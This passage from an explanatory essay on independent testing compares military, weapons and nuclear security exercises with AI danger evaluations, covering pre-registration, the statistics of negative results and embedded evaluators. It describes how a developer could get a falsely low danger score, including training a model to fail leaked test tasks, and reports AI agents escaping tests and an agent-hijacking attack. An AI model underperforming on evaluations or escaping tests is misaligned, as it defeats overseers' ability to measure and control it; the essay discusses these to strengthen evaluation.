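In Millennium Challenge 2002, one command promoted the concepts, sponsored the exercise and could give orders to the staff who ruled on the fighting. Military and nuclear testers often divide these jobs among people with different interests instead. Auditors and inspectors have documented how well this separation works, and most of the failures they found began when the tested party regained a job it was supposed to have given up.

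### Dividing the work in a wargame

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and face the consequences, without moving real forces. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, describes the roles in the Defense Department's games. A sponsor requests and generally pays for a game to explore a problem. A provider designs and runs the game, records the players' moves and analyses the results. Some of the players form a "red cell", which represents the enemy. In some games a team of experts decides the outcomes of moves, and in others the outcomes are set by chance or a table of fixed values.

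Separating these jobs makes it harder for a sponsor to protect its own plan. A sponsor that also plays the enemy will probably play the enemy it planned for, and one that adjudicates can rescue the plan after a bad move. A fixed table helps because somebody writes it before knowing which side it will favour. But no table covers every surprise, so an expert sometimes has to make a ruling. The provider should log those rulings and any changes to the rules, since nobody can tell from the final result alone whether a side won through its own decisions or someone else's. Van Riper could show how he lost control of the enemy side in Millennium Challenge largely because the control group's messages survived.

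GAO found ten sets of guidance on running wargames in use across the department, with 13 principles in common. Wargames are still vulnerable to bias because providers depend on their sponsors. Staff at the Naval War College told GAO that they can resist pressure because they are outside their sponsors' chain of command, and federally funded research centres can refuse work that would compromise their objectivity. Other internal providers may skew a game to avoid embarrassing the sponsor, and contractors may do so to win the next contract. One military command suspected that an aerospace company had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling. These are officials' accounts, and GAO did not measure how often games are biased.

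Independent providers are also in short supply. The Naval War College can meet only about 40% of the demand for its games. Eight of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as space, said they lacked the resources to run their own wargames. Outside providers can fill the gap, but they often can't get the secret information that would make a game realistic.

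After the game, the sponsor can use the results as it likes. The department set up a central repository after 2015, but most sponsors don't have to contribute to it, and several wargaming officials didn't know it existed. GAO found that some results go unrecorded or never leave the organisation that produced them, so a sponsor could probably withhold unwelcome results without anyone noticing. The department accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations, which included common standards for reporting wargame data.

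### A separate office for testing weapons

Congress imposed a stronger separation on weapons testing in 1983, when it created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic combat conditions. The military services still run these tests, but the director must approve the plan for each major weapon before its test begins. The director answers directly to the Secretary of Defense, not to the officials who buy weapons, and also reports to Congress.

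A major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon works. A bad report doesn't stop the Pentagon from buying the weapon, but it makes the purchase harder to defend.

Section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code limits the manufacturer's role in the operational test of a major weapon. Its employees can do only the jobs they would do if the military used the weapon in combat, such as certain repairs. A contractor that helped develop the weapon generally can't help set the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating the results. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer keep its model running during a test but not help set the scoring rule.

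The director's position offers less protection against the Secretary of Defense, because a legal right to report doesn't guarantee the staff needed to produce a good report. In May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from more than 90 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant functions and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The office kept its legal duties but had about half as many staff to check the plans and judge the results.

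### Who sets the threat?

American nuclear power plants must be able to repel an attack that their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has described in advance. The description, called the **design basis threat**, specifies the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics, and the size of any vehicle bomb. It serves the same purpose as the threat scenario in an AI evaluation. Plants build their defences around it, so a plant that passes its tests may still be vulnerable to an attack the description leaves out.

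GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) examined how the NRC rewrote the description after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC's threat analysts studied intelligence on terrorist groups and sent a draft to the nuclear industry, state governments and other federal agencies in January 2003. The analysts collected comments while still assessing the intelligence. In April they sent their recommendations to the NRC's commissioners, who decided by majority vote. The next table shows what happened to three items that the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, had opposed.

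| Item in the draft | Industry's objections | Analysts' final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle bomb | Unlikely, easy to detect, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | The smaller size that the industry had proposed | Accepted the smaller size |
| Certain weapons | One would cost $1–7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | Removed several, kept others | Removed two more |
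| A violent insider | $2–8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but said that screening staff could reduce the likelihood |

NRC officials told GAO that further analysis, not industry views alone, had led to the changes. The analysts' reason for shrinking the bomb was that terrorists had rarely used one as large as the draft proposed. That is plausible, since officials at both the NRC and the Department of Energy said most terrorist vehicle bombs had been smaller than even the final size. The industry also lost the argument over whether to include a violent insider. But GAO pointed out that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted without any change in the intelligence. It concluded that the process created the "appearance" of industry influence, but stopped short of saying the industry had dictated the threat.

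The commissioners' decision to remove the two weapons is harder to explain. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other had appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The document recording the decision gave no reason. One commissioner wrote that the weapons were typical of an "enemy of the United States", a category that NRC rules had left to the government since 1967, originally because of fears that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. Another accepted that terrorists had become more likely to use such weapons, but asked whether a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop them.

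Terrorists' capabilities don't depend on what a private company should have to defend against, though that is a reasonable question to ask. If the regulator can drop a weapon from the official threat because of the cost of defence, a plant may pass its test because the regulator left out something dangerous. One commissioner suggested that the NRC keep the larger bomb in the threat description and exempt sites without enough land. This would have been better because officials would have had a record of which plants could not meet the full threat.

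GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, and that the commissioners write down their criteria for what is unreasonable to defend against. The NRC replied that it had combined analysis and consultation to act quickly after the 2001 attacks, and had since gone back to doing the analysis first. It resisted detailed criteria because they could restrict the commissioners' judgement. GAO later reported that a separate NRC branch now evaluates comments on proposed revisions first. Congress also passed a law in 2005 requiring the NRC to consider 12 factors when revising the threat, including attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

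### Who plays the attacker?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests each plant's defences with mock attacks, usually three over three days. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute hired the security company Wackenhut to supply and manage the attackers. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wrote to the NRC's chairman that it was "shocked" because it had expected the NRC to develop its own teams. In a reply, the NRC (2004) summarized POGO's main objection, which was that Wackenhut also supplied the guards at nearly half of the country's nuclear plants.

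When Wackenhut staged a mock attack on a plant it guarded, a weak attack would make its guards look good and help it keep the contract. At a plant guarded by a competitor, Wackenhut had a reason to attack as hard as possible. The conflict of interest could therefore distort comparisons between plants by making Wackenhut's guards look better and its competitors' guards look worse.

The NRC told Congress in October 2004 that it shared the concern about a conflict of interest, and it described several safeguards. The attackers would be guards from other plants, trained to attack rather than defend, and NRC staff would choose the scenarios, supervise the attackers and judge the results. These rules took important decisions away from Wackenhut. But guards from other plants could still work for the same company as the guards being tested, and choosing the scenario doesn't determine how hard the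 attackers try.

GAO saw some evidence that the attackers tried hard. At one site, attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had "killed" them first. The owner then spent $37 million on improvements in six months, and the plant did well when the NRC tested it again. So the tests could produce embarrassing results for a plant, but one site isn't enough to tell whether attackers tried equally hard everywhere.

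A less publicized cause of the unclear outcomes was the training of the controllers, who each follow and observe one participant in a mock attack. The NRC relied on the plants to supply and train these controllers, and the site with the unclear results had used employee volunteers with no background in security. The NRC concluded that the volunteers' level of training contributed to the unclear results, along with problems in the laser equipment that simulated gunfire. The plant supplied the people whose observations the judges needed, so it could make the test less informative without influencing the attackers or the judges.

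### Who sees the test beforehand?

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee makes nuclear weapon components and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards, who worked for Wackenhut, defended it in four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them, but they won all four. The site's manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation.

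The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. They denied that this had affected their actions or their instructions to others. The inspectors watched the simulations and saw that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way. They concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them. This doesn't prove that the guards would otherwise have lost, since the simulations could have been wrong. But without the simulations' prediction for comparison, the four victories might have been taken as evidence of good security.

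The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, and guards had put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that registered simulated gunshots. The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it. Two Wackenhut employees whom witnesses had named denied sharing secret details. They said training focused on the site's weakest points, which were also the most likely targets in a test, so a guard could have mistaken good preparation for a leak.

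Wackenhut had also helped plan the tests in detail, and part of its pay depended on its performance. The inspectors recommended that the department reconsider whether one contractor should both plan the tests and defend the site in them.

In 2012 the site had a similar problem with a written test. After a security breach that July, the Department of Energy sent inspectors to examine the guard force. On 29 August, one of them found a copy of the next day's knowledge test in a guard's patrol vehicle. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that the inspectors had sent the test, with its answers, to the company running the site so that it could check the questions for accuracy. The company passed it to a manager at the guard contractor, and guard supervisors then distributed it widely as a training aid.

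The contractor's staff said they hadn't meant to cheat. The inspector general doubted this, partly because the document was clearly marked as a test. One officer had also warned colleagues by email that it would not be a good idea for a guard to be holding the questions during an audit. The department stopped the testing and rewrote the questions. Oak Ridge Today reported that the guard contractor, which had since changed its name, later lost its contract at Y-12.

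The more general problem was that the government lacked the expertise to check its own test. The federal security official at Y-12 had also received the questions but didn't think commenting on them was his job. Officials said their counterparts at many sites didn't know enough about guard operations to comment on test questions, which is why test materials went to the contractors. Letting fewer people see a test is a good precaution, but the tester also needs an independent person who can judge whether the questions are right. The answers to FrontierMath also reached a party with a stake in the score.

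### Matching the roles to an AI evaluation

Most of these jobs have a clear counterpart in an AI capability evaluation.

| Job in an exercise | Counterpart in an AI evaluation | How a developer could use it to get a low danger score |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Whoever requests and pays for the evaluation | Drop an evaluation that is going badly |
| Threat-setter | Whoever writes the threat scenario | Leave out attacks that would need expensive safeguards |
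| Designer | Whoever chooses the tasks and the harness | Choose tasks that miss the model's strengths |
| Mock attacker | The model, together with the people who do the elicitation | Stop improving the prompts early |
| Controller | Whoever runs the test and keeps the logs | Keep too little detail for anyone to check the result |
| Adjudicator | Whoever applies the scoring rule and decides unclear cases | Choose the rule after seeing the scores |
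| Analyst | Whoever compares the result with the threshold and writes it up | Report only the most favourable run |

The mock attacker's role deserves the most attention. If the developer employs the people who do the elicitation, they are in much the same position as Wackenhut's attackers at a plant that Wackenhut guarded. Even if an outsider approves the scenario and scoring rule, the score can be misleadingly low because nobody tried hard enough. The NRC's approach suggests using people from elsewhere and training them specifically to attack. For AI, this could mean outside specialists working alongside the developer's engineers, who know the model best.

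Experience with nuclear plants also suggests separating the threat scenario from decisions about cost. One group could estimate what attackers might do with a model's help, and another could decide which of those risks justify new safeguards. A developer could still argue that a safeguard is too expensive, but it would have to do so openly instead of removing the attack from the test.

Guards who know the scenario in advance do better, which is the result they want. A developer gains in the same way from advance knowledge of a benchmark that it uses for marketing. On a danger test, however, the developer may want a low score, and leaked answers would tend to raise it. The developer could instead train the model to fail or refuse the leaked tasks while leaving its broader ability intact. Keeping the tasks secret helps in both cases, but an evaluator who suspects a leak should look for inflated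 scores on marketing benchmarks and suspiciously low scores on danger tests.

Some AI tests are also much cheaper to run. A live test at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000, thousands of times as much as one of UK AISI's hacking runs. A nuclear plant has to build its barriers for one size of bomb, but an AI evaluator can test a model with both a small budget and a large one and publish both results. Many disputes about assumptions therefore don't need to be settled. But cheap reruns also make it easier to repeat a test until it gives a convenient result, so an evaluator needs to log every run. Uplift studies with real novices are still expensive.

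The speed of AI development makes it harder to copy these arrangements. The NRC planned to test each plant every three years, and gave plants about 18 months to make the 2003 changes. A plant's walls and guard posts don't change much in that time. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI released the much stronger Astra in September. If an independent body waited for a new model to appear before recruiting experts and negotiating access, it could easily finish after the next model was on sale.

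Outsiders can avoid some of this delay by recruiting people to do the elicitation, and settling the threat scenario and scoring rule, before the model exists. They can only find the right prompts and harness once it exists, which is also when they most need the developer's help.

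## Does fixing the plan in advance protect the result?

Outside evaluators can settle the threat scenario and scoring rule before a model exists, but readers also need a way to check that nobody changed them after seeing the scores. Researchers in medicine and psychology use **pre-registration** for this. Before collecting data, they write down their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, and upload them to a repository such as ClinicalTrials.gov, AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework, which records the date. Some repositories let them keep the plan hidden until they publish. The finished paper links to the plan so that readers can compare the two.

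Researchers may still depart from the plan or follow up on patterns they hadn't expected, as long as they say which analyses they planned and which they added later. The most important entry in the plan is usually the **primary outcome**, the single measure that will decide the main question. Suppose researchers test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If they name one outcome in advance and judge the drug by that alone, the chance is 5%.

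### The record in medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered before its results, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered before their results, and only 2 (8%) found a significant benefit.

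Twelve of the 25 later trials found significant benefits on other heart-related outcomes. If their researchers had been free to present one of those as the main result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have looked positive, about the same share as in the earlier trials. This is the best evidence in the paper that registration made the difference, though it doesn't show that the earlier researchers switched outcomes.

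Kaplan and Irvin say their data can't establish the cause, because many things changed around 2000. They found little support for some rival explanations. The later trials compared treatments with a placebo about as often as the earlier ones, and almost all had some industry support, which should have made positive results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Registration is also weak evidence that a plan was fixed in advance, because Kaplan and Irvin counted any trial registered before publication. Of the 25 trials, 18 had started before 2000, so some researchers may have registered their plans years into the work.

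In psychology, some journals offer a stricter version called a registered report. Before anyone knows the results, reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish the study. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

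That gap is very large, but researchers choose which format to use, and they may choose registered reports for riskier ideas or for replicating findings they already doubt. Registered reports also combine a fixed plan with outside review and a promise to publish, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the plan. Evidence on ordinary pre-registration in psychology is mixed, and pre-registered studies don't reliably report fewer positive results than similar studies without a plan. The review and the promise to publish may therefore matter at least as much as fixing the plan in advance.

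### A protocol for AI evaluations

In 2026, Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, adapted pre-registration to AI. Their protocol has six phases:

1. The team states why it is running the evaluation, what it will test and what would count as success. It also lists its resources and constraints.
2. It compares possible methods, justifies its choice and specifies how it will analyse the data.
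3. It writes a project plan and asks others to comment. In step 3.2, it then submits everything so far to a time-stamped repository. This registration can be public, or the team can share it only with a review board or another trusted party.
4. It runs a pilot, fixes any problems, documents each change and then collects the full data.
5. It explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks unusual results.
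6. It draws conclusions and reviews the process. In step 6.4, it files a final report that explains every departure from the registered plan.

The fifth phase lets the team adjust its analysis after a first look at the data, when the team is most tempted to make changes that favor the result it wants. How well the plan protects the result depends on how honestly the team fills in the final report and whether anyone compares that report with the original plan.

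Carro and colleagues illustrated the protocol with five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so it is too early to know whether it changes what evaluators report. They consider it a poor fit for tests with very short deadlines and less suitable for uplift studies. They also doubt that it covers everything a large developer must do to evaluate a frontier model. These exceptions include much of the testing for dangerous capabilities.

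### A registered trial with novices

Hong and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that they registered their trial on AsPredicted (entry 235922) before the participants began. They registered a detailed statistical plan (entry 249463) after the trial had started, but before the analysts knew which group each participant was in.

The 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

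| Analysis | Status | With AI | Internet only | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Primary outcome | 5.2% | 6.6% | No significant difference (P = 0.759) |
| Growing cells, everyone | Planned, secondary | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, participants with good attendance | Planned, supporting | 79.7% | 62.5% | Significant (P = 0.025) |
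| A typical task, from a model of all five tasks | Chosen after the results | – | – | 1.4 times the success rate with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Without a stated primary outcome, someone campaigning against AI risk could have led with the third row and a developer with the first, and both would have been quoting real results. The fourth row is a reasonable attempt to learn more from a trial that few people finished, and the paper clearly labels it as post hoc. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, also gives the primary result before describing a "positive trend".

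The researchers changed some of their rules. After the trial, they lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little DNA to reach it. They also replaced the registered statistical test, which is unreliable when very few people succeed. Both changes could have affected the primary result, but the researchers made them before unblinding, when they couldn't know which group would benefit. AI evaluators could do the same by having people decide unclear cases without knowing the model's total score or how close it is to its threshold.

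Registration couldn't fix the trial's lack of statistical power. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It found no significant difference in the primary outcome, but the 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial doesn't rule out a large effect in either direction.

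The team also benefited from predictions made before the results were known. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. The respondents forecast success rates on the core tasks of 12% with the internet and 27% with AI, far above the actual results. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial calls such predictions "a very useful reference point". They also make it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious. Reuel and colleagues, in their advice on evaluation reports, ask evaluators to record, before each run, the performance they expect.

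### Other registered evaluations

Few other AI evaluations seem to have a registered plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), a study of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives the desired result), has an unusually strong one. The researchers first tested 14 existing models in 11 configurations. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, configurations, scoring rules, exclusions and criteria for including future models. They then tested the six eligible models that companies released afterwards. Nobody could have tried the plan on those models beforehand, because they didn't exist.

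*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, also has a registered plan and lists its deviations. But it says only that the plan was registered before the preprint was released, so it is unclear whether the plan came before the data. *PROMPT* (Hu, Sandhu and Wasif, 2026) offers a reusable protocol for testing the prompts of medical AI systems, with locked test material and scorers who don't know which prompt they are judging.

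According to Carro and colleagues, UK AISI has said that it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. Its researchers have also criticized tests of "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its users, for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that these researchers now define hypotheses before designing such tests. This is good practice, but outsiders can confirm that the hypotheses came first only if the researchers also register them.

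The most striking figures on adoption come from a developer seeking funding on the site Manifund for a tool that registers evaluation plans. The developer says that Reuel and colleagues looked for a pre-registration in the records of 635 benchmarks and found none. The developer also read 29 case studies from a Singaporean testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass marks, and could work out the rule for passing in only three. Low adoption helps the case for funding the tool, so somebody else should repeat both counts.

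### A plan for the invented hacking test

A plan for the invented hacking test could fit on one page. The next table uses the same figures as before, with 155 exercises for tuning, 40 unseen exercises, a novice score of 15% and a threshold of 30%. Its other numbers are also invented.

| Item | What the team commits to |
|---|---|
| Model version | The final version before release, with refusals removed, identified by a digital fingerprint of its files. A new version needs a new test. |
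| Tasks | The 40 unseen exercises. Two outsiders solve each one beforehand to confirm that it works. Afterwards, only someone who hasn't seen the scores can declare an exercise broken. |
| Elicitation | At least 300 hours on the tuning exercises, and then until three changes in a row each add no more than one solved exercise. |
| Attempts | Ten independent attempts per exercise, since the novices could also try repeatedly. |
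| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt. If the model solves more than two exercises only in the second half of this budget, the team repeats the test with 100 million. |
| Cheating | A success that relies on a leaked answer counts as a failure. The team also publishes the score with these counted as successes. |
| Primary measure | The number of exercises with at least one valid success. |
| Threshold | With 12 or more, the developer adds safeguards. With 6 or fewer, it may report that the model is below the threshold. With 7 to 11, the result is undecided and the team tests more exercises. |
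| Stopping rule | The team runs all 400 attempts, whatever the early scores. If equipment fails, it repeats the affected attempts and keeps both logs. |
| Changes | The team may propose a change, but an outside reviewer who hasn't seen any scores must approve it. The team logs the date, the reason and what everyone involved had seen. |

The 400 attempts would cost around $4,000 at UK AISI's average of about $10 per run. Recording in advance how to treat cheating would prevent the kind of choice that produced such different results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

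The undecided range allows for luck in the selection of exercises. A model that can solve 30% of all exercises of this kind will solve 6 or fewer of a random 40 about 2% of the time, and 7 or fewer almost 6% of the time. A developer that wants to keep the risk of a false all-clear below 5% therefore has to set the cutoff at 6. The invented team had 9 valid successes with only one attempt per exercise, so under this plan it couldn't have published "below our threshold".

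The same calculation shows a weakness in the plan. A model no better than the novices, with a true success rate of 15%, would solve more than 6 of the 40 exercises about 39% of the time. The team needs more exercises, and it is better to discover that while writing the plan than after an unwelcome result.

### Improvisation, leaks and bad rules

A plan fixed in advance can still leave room for improvisation, which evaluators might say elicitation depends on. An engineer may notice halfway through that the model works much better with a different tool, and the score under a rigid plan would then understate what the model can do. The sample plan therefore fixes the minimum effort but leaves the prompts open until the final test. If someone finds a better harness after that, the team should run it and publish the new score beside the planned one, labelled as exploratory. Sören Mindermann, who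 worked on a study of blackmail by AI models, told Transformer that fast-changing capabilities still require quicker, less rigorous exploration alongside careful experiments.

Time is a related problem. According to METR's post on the biology trial, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Companies launched four new frontier models while that trial ran. But a team could write most of the sample plan months ahead and reuse it with new exercises.

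Publishing a plan can also leak the tasks or give an attacker instructions for carrying out the threat scenario. To avoid this, a team can seal the plan by keeping the file secret and publishing only its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. An independent time-stamping service dates the fingerprint. When the team later shows the plan to an auditor or the public, they can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nothing has changed. The tasks themselves can stay secret even longer.

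Sealing a plan still leaves loopholes. A dishonest developer could seal one plan with a threshold of 20% and another with 40%, then reveal whichever suits the score. To prevent this, an outside body could keep a numbered list of every plan sealed for each model. The developer could also run the test privately before sealing anything, unless it has to seal the plan before the model is trained. The tool described on Manifund proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but its maker acknowledges that the tool can't yet link the plan to the run that followed.

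A harder objection to answer is that setting a bad rule in advance doesn't make it better. US Joint Forces Command defined success before Millennium Challenge, but its definition left no way to reject the concept it was testing. Registration would have preserved this flaw, but it would also have given critics a chance to point it out before the exercise, when nobody knew whom it would help. A team that discovers a bad rule later can publish the result under both the old rule and the new one. Readers should be most suspicious of a late change when it helps the people who made it and they had already seen the scores.

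The funding appeal on Manifund includes a good example of an openly reported change. Its author had promised to stop seeking money for the tool if it failed a test of demand by 1 December 2026, but later moved the deadline to February 2027 and broadened the test. The author added a dated correction explaining both changes, so readers can see the old terms and judge whether the new ones are too generous.

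A developer may also know enough to choose a convenient rule before the test begins. If its last model scored 22%, it can guess roughly how the next one will do and set the threshold at 40%. The plan would be biased even though it was registered before the test. Registration also can't stop a developer from revising its thresholds between models, though it would leave a record of which wording applied to which test. Someone without a stake in the result still has to review the plan, as reviewers do for registered reports.

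### One success and a hundred failures

Suppose the model fails an exercise in every planned attempt, and a week later an engineer gets it to succeed with an unregistered prompt. The developer can't dismiss the success just because it was unplanned. One valid success shows that the capability exists, however the engineer found it, since others can read the log and repeat the attack. The two previously unknown browser flaws that Astra found during OpenAI's tests are evidence of this kind.

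The success must be valid, so a leaked answer or a lucky guess doesn't count. A single success is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds, which matters if the threshold is a percentage. It also doesn't show that the model helps people. In the biology trial, five participants completed all three core tasks with only the internet, so without a comparison group, a success by someone using AI would be little evidence that the AI helped.

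Failures are much weaker evidence. If a model fails in *n* independent attempts, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This upper limit is 26% after 10 failures, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000.

Even 3% may be too high, because an attacker can try repeatedly as well. With a 3% chance per attempt, someone who tries 100 times will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that such an attacker has less than a 10% chance of success, an evaluator would need to see about 2,840 failures in a row. At $10 per attempt, testing a single exercise would cost more than $28,000.

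All of these figures assume that the attacker uses the same model, prompts and harness as the evaluator. No number of failures with a poor harness can rule out success with a better one. The biology trial had a similar limit. Pictures of the participants' work might have helped the models spot mistakes, but 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image. METR warns in its post that such trials may understate what models can do in the real world, where users have more time to learn and other people build better tools.

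An evaluator can never show that a capability is absent under all conditions, only that a particular model failed after a stated amount of effort by people with stated skills. Pre-registration is especially useful for these claims because readers can compare the effort a team promised with the effort recorded in its logs. A developer that promised 300 hours of elicitation and stopped after 50 could still publish its low score, but readers would know that it hadn't finished the test.

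## When is an outside evaluator independent?

Both a registered plan and the test itself need a reviewer with no stake in the result, and hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee one. Gujarat's audit firms were separate companies, but many filed false readings for the factories that chose and paid them. An AI developer may also choose its evaluator, pay it, do other business with it, set its questions or control its conclusions. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects and not in others.

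These questions became pressing in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in **embedded evaluators**, outsiders who work temporarily inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise.

### What the evaluators asked for

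On 18 September, a group of twelve research organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its first hundred or so signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. More than 200 people had signed by early October, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). They set five minimum conditions:

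1. **Independence.** Developers don't own or govern the evaluator and have no other significant business with it. No payment or reward depends on what the evaluator finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control, and discloses and reduces its conflicts of interest.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Each developer embeds more than one organisation and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
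3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only a short list of interests, such as security and privacy.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions are protected from retaliatory lawsuits and can be confident of keeping their funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data and tools as the senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk to staff one on one.

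The first condition allows a developer to pay its evaluator, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. The fourth condition matters because a developer could pay a fixed fee and then not renew the contract after a harsh report. A developer can meet all five conditions and still choose its own evaluator.

The signatories included the heads of Transluce and Vals AI and staff from METR and SecureBio, which all evaluate AI. They signed in a personal capacity, but their employers could gain from these rules. For example, a small nonprofit can easily meet the ban on other business, but a large consulting firm would find it hard. The ban is still sensible, and most of the other conditions would help any honest evaluator.

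### How much must the evaluator take on trust?

In January, Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for METR, Transluce or Apollo Research, proposed a scale for outside audits. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
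| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted about the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A higher level requires deeper access, but it doesn't ensure that the auditor wants to find problems. A close friend of the chief executive could have every document that AAL-4 requires and still overlook a deception. A completely independent auditor at AAL-1, meanwhile, could miss whatever the company left out. Brundage and colleagues therefore add separate rules on independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers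 and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period.

### Who chooses?

At present, AI developers choose their own outside evaluators. Anthropic picked METR, SecureBio and Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluation team.

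The four evaluators seem well chosen. Even thezvi, a critic of OpenAI's terms, approved of all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But each evaluator knows who will decide on the next invitation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

Government institutes also need a developer's invitation to test its models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. In July 2025, CAISI helped look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It found two new flaws and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. So developers do sometimes invite testers who find serious faults. But OpenAI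 could fix these faults and sell a safer product. It would lose much more if testers found that a model was too dangerous to release.

A third body could narrow the choice of evaluators. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in March that a network of evaluators set up by the European Commission might draw up a shortlist of qualified reviewers. In the United States, the nonprofit Fathom wants the government to license "independent verification organizations". It helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026. The bill includes a licensing provision, which OpenAI supports. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

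A list or licence can exclude incompetent evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient one that qualifies. To prevent this, someone other than the developer must assign the evaluator, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

### Who pays?

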